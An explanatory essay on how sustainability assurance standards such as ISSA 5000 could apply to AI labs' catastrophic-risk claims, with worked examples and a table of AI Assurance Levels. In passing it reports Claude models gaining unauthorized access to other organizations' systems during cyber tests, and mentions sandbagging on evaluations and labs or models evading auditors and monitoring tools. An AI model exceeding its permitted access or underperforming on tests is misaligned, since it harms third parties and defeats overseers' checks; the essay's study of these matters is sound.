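# Assuring corporate claims about catastrophic AI risk: lessons from greenwashing

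## Background: corporate risk claims, greenwashing and assurance

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly publish statements about whether those models could cause a catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems. Anthropic concluded, among other things, that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anyone could read that conclusion and the evidence published with it, but ordinary readers could not see what else Anthropic's staff knew. How could an outsider tell whether the conclusion matched what the staff knew?

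Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, review the section on automated research together with some non-public material (METR, 2026). The section drew on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at giving calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

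So the claim was right, as far as METR could tell, but the published support for it was inadequate. Someone who read only the report could not have been sure of either point. The result was different in the next round, when METR had far more access to internal data. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

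This problem arose earlier in sustainability reporting. A company knows things about its emissions, suppliers and plans that most readers of its environmental report do not.

### Greenwashing and catastrophic risk

Greenwashing is making a company, product or fund appear more environmentally sound than it is. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word in 1986, in an essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet. The crudest method is to publish a false number, but a company can also select true numbers that flatter it or set a target with no plan to meet it. The AI counterpart, safety-washing, is making an AI company or product appear safer, or more committed to safety, than it is.

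Labs can also overstate risk. A warning that a model may be too dangerous to release is partly a claim that the model is powerful, and customers and investors may read it that way. Assurance has to be able to detect both overstated and understated risks.

California's legislature has put numbers on "catastrophic". Under SB 53, the AI transparency law whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.)

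The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition excludes harm from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also specifies a "single incident", so fifty-one deaths in fifty-one separate incidents do not count. A chief executive who talks about catastrophe in an interview may mean something much larger than the statute requires, and anyone checking the remark has to first establish what the executive meant.

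California's SB 53 requires labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The law forbids materially misleading statements about such risk, but it does not require independent verification of what labs publish. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill's backers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 as one of their concessions to opponents.

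### Five kinds of claim

Labs make these statements in interviews and in several kinds of documents. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is a safety framework whose current version took effect on July 8. A model report, which most labs call a system card, comes out with a new model. A risk report covers a company's models over a period, and Anthropic's second is its August *Risk Report* (2026). A company files a share prospectus before it first sells stock to the public.

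A single document may mix claims that need quite different evidence. It helps to sort them by what would make them true.

| Kind of claim | What an outsider would have to check | Where it mostly appears |
|---|---|---|
| Past fact | Records of what happened, and whether they are complete | Model reports, risk reports |
| Present capability | Test results, and whether the tests can still register the ability | Model reports |
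| Probability of harm | The method, assumptions and data behind the estimate | Risk reports, share prospectuses |
| Commitment | The plan and resources behind it, and later what the company did | Safety frameworks |
| Opinion | Whether the speaker holds it, and what the speaker knew | Interviews |

A company's claim about past events can accurately report what its search found and still be incomplete because the search missed something. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the missing set in August because they were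 assembling files to share with METR, an outside organization, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a first-stage scan over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The company reported no further cases as severe.

Anthropic made a claim about present capability in its model report on Claude Fable 5.1, writing that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Tests can support such a claim while models can still score higher on them. In its August risk report, the company conceded, about an unreleased system it calls Model 2, that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because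 it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This capability claim is awkward to check because an outsider would have to judge whether OpenAI's evidence left the question open.

Probability claims cannot be confirmed from records. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic based that rating on eight subsidiary claims, most of them graded in words. For example, it rated unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it exists, "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can follow the reasoning but cannot tell whether a second competent team would have given the same ratings.

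Such a rating can also change when the outside threat has not. A security commentator's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted a second revision, this one to the rating for risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had revised its earlier, more favorable rating after disclosing an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in a classifier that automatically filters dangerous content.

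A commitment is a claim about what the company will do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals from its safety roadmap by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Once a lab says it has met a goal, it is making a claim about the past, and an outsider with access could ask for evidence, such as the internal report. Before then, the outsider can inspect only the plan. Labs also rewrite their commitments, so anyone checking one needs to know which version was in force. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from late April, let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports, and by July the company was on version 3.4.

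Opinions are the hardest claims to check. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Unless a method produced this estimate, it is an opinion, even though it is stated as a probability. A checker can then ask only whether Amodei believes it and whether he knows of anything inside the company that suggests otherwise.

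Share prospectuses mix several of these kinds. Anthropic's, which became public in October 2026, has about 94 pages of risk disclosures out of roughly 300, and Nolan quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Two months earlier, in a risk report, the company had rated the misalignment risk from its models as low. The two statements are compatible because the report was about particular models in a particular period, while the prospectus was about what advanced AI systems could do. A company selling shares has reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors may sue over one it left out, but it is tempted to play down the dangers when it writes about a product it wants people to use.

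### The parts of an assurance engagement

Assurance is an independent party's evidence-based conclusion about whether a company's statement meets stated criteria. The most widely used rules for assurance come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which also writes the international standards for financial audits. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) describes the elements of assurance.

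Suppose a cement maker states that it emitted 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. The cement maker is responsible for the statement, an assurance provider examines it, and the intended readers, such as investors or customers, will rely on it. The underlying matter is the gas the company actually emitted. The company produces the statement by measuring that matter against criteria, in this case an accounting method that specifies which plants to count and how to convert fuel burned into tonnes of gas. The provider examines evidence such as fuel invoices and meter readings, then signs a written report with a conclusion at one of two levels of confidence, limited or reasonable.

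According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (January 2025), the criteria against which a claim is measured must produce information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The same staff paper counts omissions and information that obscures or misleads as misstatements, whether accidental or deliberate. This covers much greenwashing, including cases where every published number is correct.

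Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them already have several of these parts: a company making a statement, an outside reviewer, a public that reads the reports and reviews, and a written result. The criteria are weak because there is no equivalent of the cement maker's accounting method, a shared procedure that would lead two competent people to the same judgment of "very low" risk. In its May review, METR organized its findings under analytical rigor, adequacy of information and recommendations for reducing risk. These headings are sensible, but they do not specify how much evidence is needed to call a risk "very low".

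The evidence available to reviewers has varied a great deal too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument but cannot compare it with the underlying records, which is the comparison needed to answer the opening question. The August report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may well be good, but an assurance provider has to be independent of the company, and Claude is Anthropic's product.

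People often use "audit", "evaluation" and "certification" interchangeably with "assurance". A financial audit is one type of assurance, on financial statements. Someone testing a model runs it on tasks and records what it does, whereas an assurance provider examines a statement that somebody else has made. The IAASB guide similarly distinguishes attestation engagements, in which the company does the measuring and the provider checks the result, from direct engagements, in which the provider does the measuring. ISSA 5000 covers only attestation engagements.

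Test results can be evidence in an assurance engagement. But when Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 report that external testing by METR had produced findings "consistent with this assessment", the company was describing a tester's findings. In an assurance report, the assurance provider would state and sign its own conclusion about the company's assessment.

Certification falls outside assurance because it applies to a product. A certifier compares a kettle with a fixed safety specification and allows the maker to print a mark on it, which informs buyers about the kettle but not about the maker's annual report. Advisory work also falls outside assurance, because a consultant who helps a lab improve its risk assessment usually writes for the lab alone, may not gather enough evidence to support a conclusion, and issues no assurance report. Such work can be very valuable to the company, as the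 IAASB guide acknowledges, but it doesn't help outside readers judge the company's claims.

### From environmental reports to ISSA 5000

Companies were publishing environmental reports well before there was an international standard for assuring them, so assurance providers had to rely on general rules. In 2003 the IAASB issued ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, which it revised in 2013. In 2012 it added ISAE 3410 for statements of greenhouse-gas emissions. ISAE 3000 continued to cover the rest of a sustainability report, such as water use and labor practices.

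ISSA 5000, which the IAASB issued in November 2024, covers all of it. According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the standard applies to assurance on information for reporting periods that start on or after December 15, 2026, and on figures stated as of a single date from that day on. For a company whose financial year starts in January, 2027 is therefore the first full year under the standard, and the assurance report will normally follow in 2028. Providers may apply the standard earlier. They need not be accountants, but they must follow ethics and quality-management rules at least as demanding as the international ones. The IAASB staff's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contains eight model reports, including some in which the provider does not give a clean conclusion.

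The IAASB cannot require anyone to use its standard, ISSA 5000, so each country decides whether to adopt it. By September 2026, the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard or a local equivalent, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and South Africa. Australia's version already applied to periods beginning in January 2025. The United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, was not on the list. The US regulator for audits of listed companies writes its own standards instead of adopting the IAASB's, but the American accountants' institute is working to bring its rules closer to ISSA 5000.

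ISSA 5000 covers only sustainability information, so it doesn't apply directly to a lab's risk report. ISAE 3410 is due to be withdrawn when ISSA 5000 takes effect, but ISAE 3000 will stay in use for other subjects, and a lab that wanted assurance on a catastrophic-risk claim today would most naturally use it. The lab would need more than a general assurance standard. According to the IAASB guide, trustworthy sustainability reporting also depends on a suitable reporting framework or other criteria, and on ethical rules for those who prepare and check the information. Labs could borrow much of the assurance standard and the ethical rules from accounting, but California's law gives little help with the reporting criteria. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the law prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain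 whether and how they assess and manage the risk.

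## Limited and reasonable assurance

Before starting work, an assurance provider agrees with the company how confident the provider must be in its final conclusion. ISSA 5000 offers two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, and defines both by engagement risk, the chance that the provider gives a clean conclusion on materially misstated information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), a local edition of the standard, defines a reasonable assurance engagement as one in which the provider reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level". A provider giving limited assurance may leave more risk, as long as the amount is acceptable in the circumstances. The definitions contain no percentages, so each provider has to judge what is acceptable.

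The conclusions are also worded differently. With reasonable assurance, the provider gives an opinion, for example that the cement maker measured its emissions, in all material respects, by its stated accounting method. With limited assurance, the provider writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the figure is materially wrong. Because this wording reports only what the provider came across, a provider that had looked at very little could write it truthfully.

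ISSA 5000 requires limited assurance to be "meaningful", which means likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". According to the IAASB guide, limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, with no fixed minimum of follow-up checks. Two companies can therefore publish identically worded limited assurance conclusions even if their assurers did very different amounts of work.

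Reasonable assurance has limits as well, because providers test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

The same guide, though written for professionals, concedes that the practical difference between the levels may be hard to understand. Ordinary readers get some help from the assurance report. The IAASB staff's model reports for limited engagements include a warning that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given, and a summary of the work performed. Careful readers should start with that summary, because the conclusion alone cannot show where in the range the engagement fell.

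### How the work differs

Many requirements in ISSA 5000 have two paragraphs, one marked L for limited assurance and one marked R for reasonable assurance. The first difference between them is how finely the provider divides up the information.

In a limited engagement the provider assesses the risk of misstatement for each disclosure, such as the company's emissions for the year. In a reasonable engagement it assesses the risk for each assertion inside the disclosure. A company that publishes an emissions figure is asserting several things at once, most of them implicitly:

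- the emissions occurred, and in the year stated;
- they came from facilities the company controls;
- the figure covers every source within the reporting boundary;
- the company used appropriate conversion factors;
- the method is consistent with last year's.

A provider that has to consider completeness separately is more likely to ask about a missing plant than one that only checks whether the total looks right.

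The provider also has to learn about the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of the published report. In a limited engagement, it can do much of this by asking questions. It has to find out which risks the company identified, but not necessarily how the company looked for them. In a reasonable engagement, it also has to understand and assess how the company looked for risks, and it has to do more than ask questions, for instance by observing staff or reading board minutes. The IAASB guide warns that a company that identified no risks may simply have a poor process for identifying them, a caution that applies well to labs.

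In a limited engagement, the provider does not have to understand the company's control activities, which are detailed checks such as reconciliations and approvals, unless it plans to rely on them. In a reasonable engagement, it must understand the relevant ones. It must also always treat management override, where executives bypass their company's controls, as a serious fraud risk. And it must consider testing every material disclosure directly, even one it has rated low-risk, because that rating is a judgment and could be wrong.

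Analytical checks compare a reported figure with an expectation based on other information. In a limited engagement, the provider may only need an expectation about the direction of change, for example that water use should rise when production rises. In a reasonable engagement, the expectation has to be precise enough to reveal a material error.

The IAASB guide illustrates this with a company whose water use has closely followed its production. This year production was constant, but reported water use was much lower than expected. The guide gives no numbers, so suppose a bottling plant normally uses 3 liters per bottle and made 100 million bottles. Its expected water use is about 300 million liters, but the company reports 240 million. Managers explain that maintenance staff fixed leaks and the company installed low-flow fixtures.

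At both levels the provider has to ask the managers about the drop. In the limited engagement it then has to consider their answer and decide whether to do more, such as inspecting the invoices for the repairs and fixtures. In the reasonable engagement it must obtain evidence for the answer. It may inspect the same invoices and may also decide that it needs the water utility's bills. The bills are much better evidence on the key question of whether the company left out a meter. An invoice shows that somebody repaired a pipe, but the company could have repaired its pipes and still left out a meter.

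If a provider in a limited engagement has reason to believe that the information may be materially misstated, it has to go beyond the planned work and do what the guide calls a "deep dive", continuing until it can conclude either that a material misstatement is unlikely or that there is one. In a reasonable engagement, the provider revises its risk assessment and collects more evidence until engagement risk is acceptably low. Providers at both levels therefore have to investigate a suspected misstatement, and limited assurance is weaker mainly because the provider does less of the work that would lead it to suspect one.

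A provider that finds a material misstatement asks the company to correct it. If the company does, it can still receive a clean conclusion, and readers of the final report may never learn about the correction. If the company refuses, the provider has to modify its conclusion.

### An AI test result at both levels

Suppose a lab publishes this statement with a new model: "We ran our full set of biological-weapons tests on the release version. It scored 54%, below our threshold of 60%." The lab has also published its testing method, so the assurance provider has criteria to work with. The example and its figures are invented.

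For limited assurance, the provider would treat the statement as a single disclosure. It would ask the testing team how they ran the tests and stored the results, and ask managers what they thought might go wrong. It might trace the 54% to a results file. As an analytical check, it could compare the score with the previous model's 52%. The new model is better at biology generally, so its score should have risen, and it did. Nothing would have come to the provider's attention to suggest that the statement was wrong, so it would give a clean conclusion.

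For reasonable assurance, the provider would check each part of the statement. It would check that the tests happened, that the 54% reflects all the runs, and that the graders marked the answers correctly. It would also check whether the team tested the release version or an earlier one, and whether it used the same settings as last time. The provider would also need to know who at the lab can delete a run or change the threshold.

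For reasonable assurance, the analytical check would have to be more precise. Suppose that for the lab's last three models, each gain of 10 points on a general biology exam came with a gain of about 8 points on the weapons tests. The new model gained 12 points on the exam, so the provider would expect a weapons score of about 62%. The reported score of 54% moved in the expected direction, which was enough for the limited check, but it is 8 points lower than expected and on the other side of the threshold.

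The staff explain that new safety training makes the model refuse many of the questions. This may well be true, but the provider needs evidence. It could read the transcripts, count the refusals and ask the lab to test a version without the refusal training. If that version scored 63%, the published sentence would be literally true but would mislead anyone who took it as a statement about the model's capabilities. The provider would ask the lab to disclose that anyone who got past the refusals would have a model above the threshold.

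Water use can follow production steadily for years, but three earlier models are a weak basis for predicting a fourth, and a new training method can break the pattern. A provider might be unable to form an expectation precise enough for reasonable assurance. It would then have to rely on direct tests, such as rerunning a sample of the lab's evaluations. Financial and sustainability auditors already recalculate figures in this way, but rerunning a weapons evaluation takes specialists, computing power and access to unreleased versions of the model.

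### What a clean conclusion is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the extra work could matter to a reader. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often labs misstate their risks or how often reviewers notice.

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are materially misstated and sound claims always pass. If the provider catches half of the misstatements, 10 misstated claims pass along with the 80 sound ones, so a claim with a clean report has a 10 in 90 chance, about 11%, of being misstated. If the provider catches 90% of the misstatements, only 2 misstated claims pass, and the chance falls to 2 in 82, or about 2.4%.

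In general, if a share *m* of claims is misstated and the provider catches a share *d* of the misstatements, the chance that a claim with a clean report is misstated is *m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*). The result depends heavily on *m*:

| Claims misstated to begin with | Provider catches none | Provider catches half | Provider catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
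| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% |

A reader who has good reason to trust a company gets about as much comfort from limited assurance (2.6%) as a more doubtful reader gets from reasonable assurance (2.4%). Limited assurance is therefore most useful where misstatements are uncommon. A reader who suspects that half of a lab's claims are misstated should still be worried after a clean limited assurance report.

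The calculation also treats all misstatements as equally easy to find, although deliberate ones are harder. Suppose 10 of the 20 misstatements are honest mistakes, of which the provider catches half, and the lab has hidden the other 10 so well that the provider catches none. Fifteen misstated claims then pass along with the 80 sound ones, and the chance that a clean report is wrong rises from 11% to about 16%.

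### What the law required in late 2026

The European Union and California both planned to start companies on limited assurance and move them to reasonable assurance later. The EU has since abandoned the second step, and California has not yet written the rules for it.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to obtain an assurance opinion on their sustainability statements. Under the original plan, the European Commission was to adopt standards for limited assurance by October 1, 2026. It was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 1, 2028, if it found that level feasible for auditors and companies. As late as January 2025, the IAASB guide described limited assurance as the EU's requirement for "the initial years of reporting".

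The EU's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), adopted on February 24 as part of a package of simplifications known as the Omnibus, removed the requirement to adopt reasonable assurance standards. The only reason given in the recital on this point is to avoid raising companies' assurance costs. The directive also postponed the deadline for the limited assurance standards to July 1, 2027, after companies complained about the work of assurance providers and asked for more flexibility. It restricted mandatory reporting to companies with more than €450 million in net turnover and more than 1,000 employees on average.

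The EU kept the requirement for limited assurance, as Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026) confirms. Until the Commission adopts its assurance standards, companies and auditors can use guidelines that European audit regulators issued in September 2024, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*. Companies can still buy reasonable assurance, but the EU no longer plans to require it.

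California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, is unrelated to the AI law SB 53. It requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their Scope 1 emissions, which come from sources they own or control, and their Scope 2 emissions, which come from the energy they buy. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the program, moved the first deadline from August 10 to November 10, 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *CARB Extends SB 253 Deadline and Previews 2027 Reporting Rules*, 2026). The first reports did not need assurance.

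The day before the deadline, a federal appeals court let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court also held that two other requirements probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech. One would require companies to report Scope 3 emissions, which arise elsewhere in their supply chains and from the use of their products. The other, in a separate law, SB 261, would require them to report their climate-related financial risks. Both are on hold. The SB 261 reports are the disclosures most like what labs write about catastrophe, so California legislators who want to strengthen the AI law should read the ruling closely.

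Assurance comes next in California's timetable, but the details are unsettled. BDO's *California Rulemakers Provide Updates on Senate Bills (SB) 253 & 261* describes limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions for reports due in 2027. CARB previewed that requirement at a workshop in July 2026, but as of August it had not formally proposed its plans (Mayer Brown, 2026). CARB intends to publish a list of acceptable assurance standards. From 2030, companies are supposed to obtain reasonable assurance on Scope 1 and 2, according to Terrascope's *SB 253 Compliance Roadmap*, but CARB has left this requirement out of its current rulemaking.

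Regulators in both places had decades of experience with measuring emissions, yet by the end of 2026 neither place had a reasonable assurance requirement in effect for companies. Requiring reasonable assurance for AI risk reports would go further than either had, on a subject that is harder to measure.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale designed for AI labs in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and focus on a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole company. The level describes confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are very poor.

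The table uses three terms for access to a model. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and read outputs, white-box access lets them examine all of the model's inner workings, and gray-box access lies in between.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some non-public information about the audited system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
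| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; past incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; material misrepresentations | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools or collusion among several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
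| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; training data and model weights; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. They recommend that every audit of the most capable AI systems reach at least AAL-1, and that the leading labs aim for AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. AAL-4 is partly modeled on arms control, and they suggest it could one day be used to verify an agreement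 between the United States and China on AI safety.

In the invented biological-weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor could turn off the safety filters around the model and run its own tests. It might find the dangerous ability directly, which a limited engagement on the lab's published sentence could easily miss. But the auditor could not reliably tell whether the lab had dropped some of its own runs. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the lab's tests and read logs and decision records, and would be expected to catch cherry-picking. It would also look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test, and check that the model it examined is the one the lab deployed.

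Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields. They include the level anyway because it gives meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. They also place some recent outside assessments of labs at this level.

Part of that admission is only about vocabulary. A financial audit gives reasonable assurance, so accountants would not call any limited engagement an audit, however good it was. More seriously, AAL-1 auditors take what the company tells them "largely at face value". ISSA 5000 does not allow that even for limited assurance. At both levels, the provider must apply professional skepticism and consider misstatements due to fraud as well as error.

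The IAASB guide gives an example of the skepticism an assurance team should show. A food company plausibly attributes a fall in its emissions to lower production during a disease lockdown. A member of the assurance team reasons that people probably bought more of the company's tinned and dry food in lockdown. The team checks the sales records before going back to the managers, and finds that sales rose. An AAL-1 auditor has some non-public information about the audited system, but may have nothing comparable to the sales records.

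The label "limited assurance" therefore overstates the assurance AAL-1 provides. A reader who knows the term from sustainability reporting would expect the auditor to have considered fraud and tested management's explanations against other evidence. AAL-2, where auditors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence, is closer to what accountants mean by limited assurance, and for some narrow claims it might support reasonable assurance. An auditor with the full test logs could perhaps give a positive opinion that a lab ran the tests it said it ran, but might be unable to give one on the probability of a catastrophe, however much access it had.

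An AAL mainly reflects how much of the company the auditor can see and how much the auditor must take on trust, while limited and reasonable assurance describe the remaining risk that the auditor's conclusion about a particular statement is wrong. A lab that advertises an audit should disclose both the level of access and the exact statement that the conclusion covers.

### Rare and very large harms

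Many mistakes in environmental reports eventually come to light. If a company understates its water use, the utility still has the bills. Mistakes in claims about rare catastrophes are much harder to detect from experience. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of a year without one is 99.99% under the lab's estimate and 99% under the true figure, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of which is right. If the assurance provider misses the error, there may be no other chance to find it before the harm occurs.

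The assurance rules also give assurers reason to do more work. Under the IAASB's scheme, an unlikely misstatement can rank among the highest risks if it would be very large. Size here refers to the misstatement, not the disaster, but understating a catastrophic risk by a factor of 100 would be a large misstatement on any measure that reflects what readers would decide. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest higher levels of assurance for the risks people worry about most and for situations where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. A lab racing its competitors to release a model has such incentives.

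The main argument on the other side is cost, which persuaded the EU. Another illustrative calculation shows when that argument holds. Suppose that relying on a misstated claim adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, and that the choice is between assurance work that catches half of misstatements and work that catches 90%. If 20% of claims are misstated, the stronger work lowers the chance that a clean report is wrong by 8.7 percentage points. For a catastrophe costing $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's AI law, the stronger work prevents about $87,000 of expected loss per clean report. For one costing $100 billion, it prevents about $8.7 million.

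For comparison, the gap between the cost estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2 is roughly $400,000 to $700,000. On these assumptions, the weaker assurance is defensible for harms near the legal threshold, but for much larger harms it would be expected to cost more than it saves. The calculation leaves out deaths and depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which nobody can verify.

Limited assurance is still useful because a provider can complete it quickly enough to repeat it for each new model, and it can expose careless errors while methods for stronger assurance develop. But a lab cannot use it to get around missing evidence. If a provider cannot obtain enough evidence even for limited assurance, it has to qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

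ISSA 5000 also allows a provider to combine the two levels in one report, giving reasonable assurance on some disclosures and limited assurance on others, provided that readers can tell which is which. For a lab, reasonable assurance could cover matters a provider can establish from records, namely which tests the staff ran, on which version of the model, with what results, and whether the list of incidents is complete. Limited assurance could cover how the lab got from those records to a rating such as "very low". Most of the work would then go into questions the provider can answer, but readers would still have only limited assurance on the judgment they care about most.

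## Assuring forecasts, targets and model results

An assurance provider can check a lab's records to see which tests its staff ran, but not to see whether a catastrophe will happen next year. A lab that rates that risk "very low" is making a model-dependent claim, which rests on a method, assumptions and data. ("Model" here means any method of calculation, not just an AI model.) Companies make many such claims about the climate, and ISSA 5000 has rules for assuring them. An assurance provider would probably use the more general ISAE 3000 for a lab's claims, but the ISSA 5000 rules show what it would have to do.

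### Estimates, forecasts and promises

The IAASB guide separates estimates, which are mostly about the present or the past, from five kinds of forward-looking information. The lab claims in the table are invented examples.

| Kind | Meaning | Sustainability example | Lab example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | An approximate value for something the company cannot measure exactly | Last year's emissions from suppliers | The share of attacks that a model's safeguards block today |
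| Forecast | A prediction from the assumptions managers think most likely | Emissions expected in 2028 | The date when a model will probably cross a danger threshold |
| Projection | What would follow from hypothetical assumptions | Costs if a carbon tax doubled | The harm that could follow if thieves copied a model |
| Scenario | A combination of a forecast and projections | Sales in a much hotter world | A story of AI speeding up AI research |
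| Target | A goal for the future | Net zero emissions by 2030 | A date for finishing a security upgrade |
| Commitment | An obligation to carry out in the future | Buying only from certified suppliers | Not releasing a model without certain safeguards |

Whether a result is labelled a forecast or a projection matters because assurance providers judge the assumptions differently. A forecast's assumptions have to be a reasonable basis for predicting what will happen, while a projection's only have to suit the purpose of the exercise. A lab can therefore properly project the consequences of a theft that it considers unlikely, but if it lets readers take the result for a forecast, it overstates the risk. It can also understate the risk, by assuming that its safeguards will hold and presenting the result as a forecast.

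A "very low" rating usually combines an estimate of what the model can do now with a forecast of what people will do with it.

### What the conclusion covers

When a company publishes a strategy or target, the provider does not have to gather evidence or reach a conclusion on whether the company will achieve it, according to the explanatory material in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISSA 5000. The provider concludes only on whether the company prepared and disclosed the information in line with its criteria, and could hardly do more while the outcome is unknown.

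Readers may well assume that assurance covers more than it does, a difference known as the expectation gap. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ) discuss it in *A case study* (2026), their guide to this part of the standard. They give the example of a reader who sees a net zero target for 2050 in an assured report and concludes that the company will reach it.

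That reader can at least look up the company's emissions in 2050. The gap is worse for a claim about a small probability, because readers may never find out whether it was right. Many would also take "assured" next to "very low risk" to mean that an independent firm had found the model safe.

Under the rule, the provider can still challenge assumptions, look for bias and ask whether the company has a plan. Courts separately consider whether the company had reasonable grounds for its statement when it made it.

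### How a provider works through a claim

Before accepting the work, the provider has to decide whether the claim can be assured. The subject must be identifiable, and the provider must be able to measure or evaluate it consistently and gather evidence about the result. A claim can be highly uncertain and still meet these conditions. A company's greenhouse gas emissions usually meet them. According to the IAASB guide, a company's effect on global temperature might not, because it is hard to separate from other causes of warming. "Our models make the world safer" would probably fail for the same reason, but "Our safeguards blocked 98% of the attacks in our published test set" could pass.

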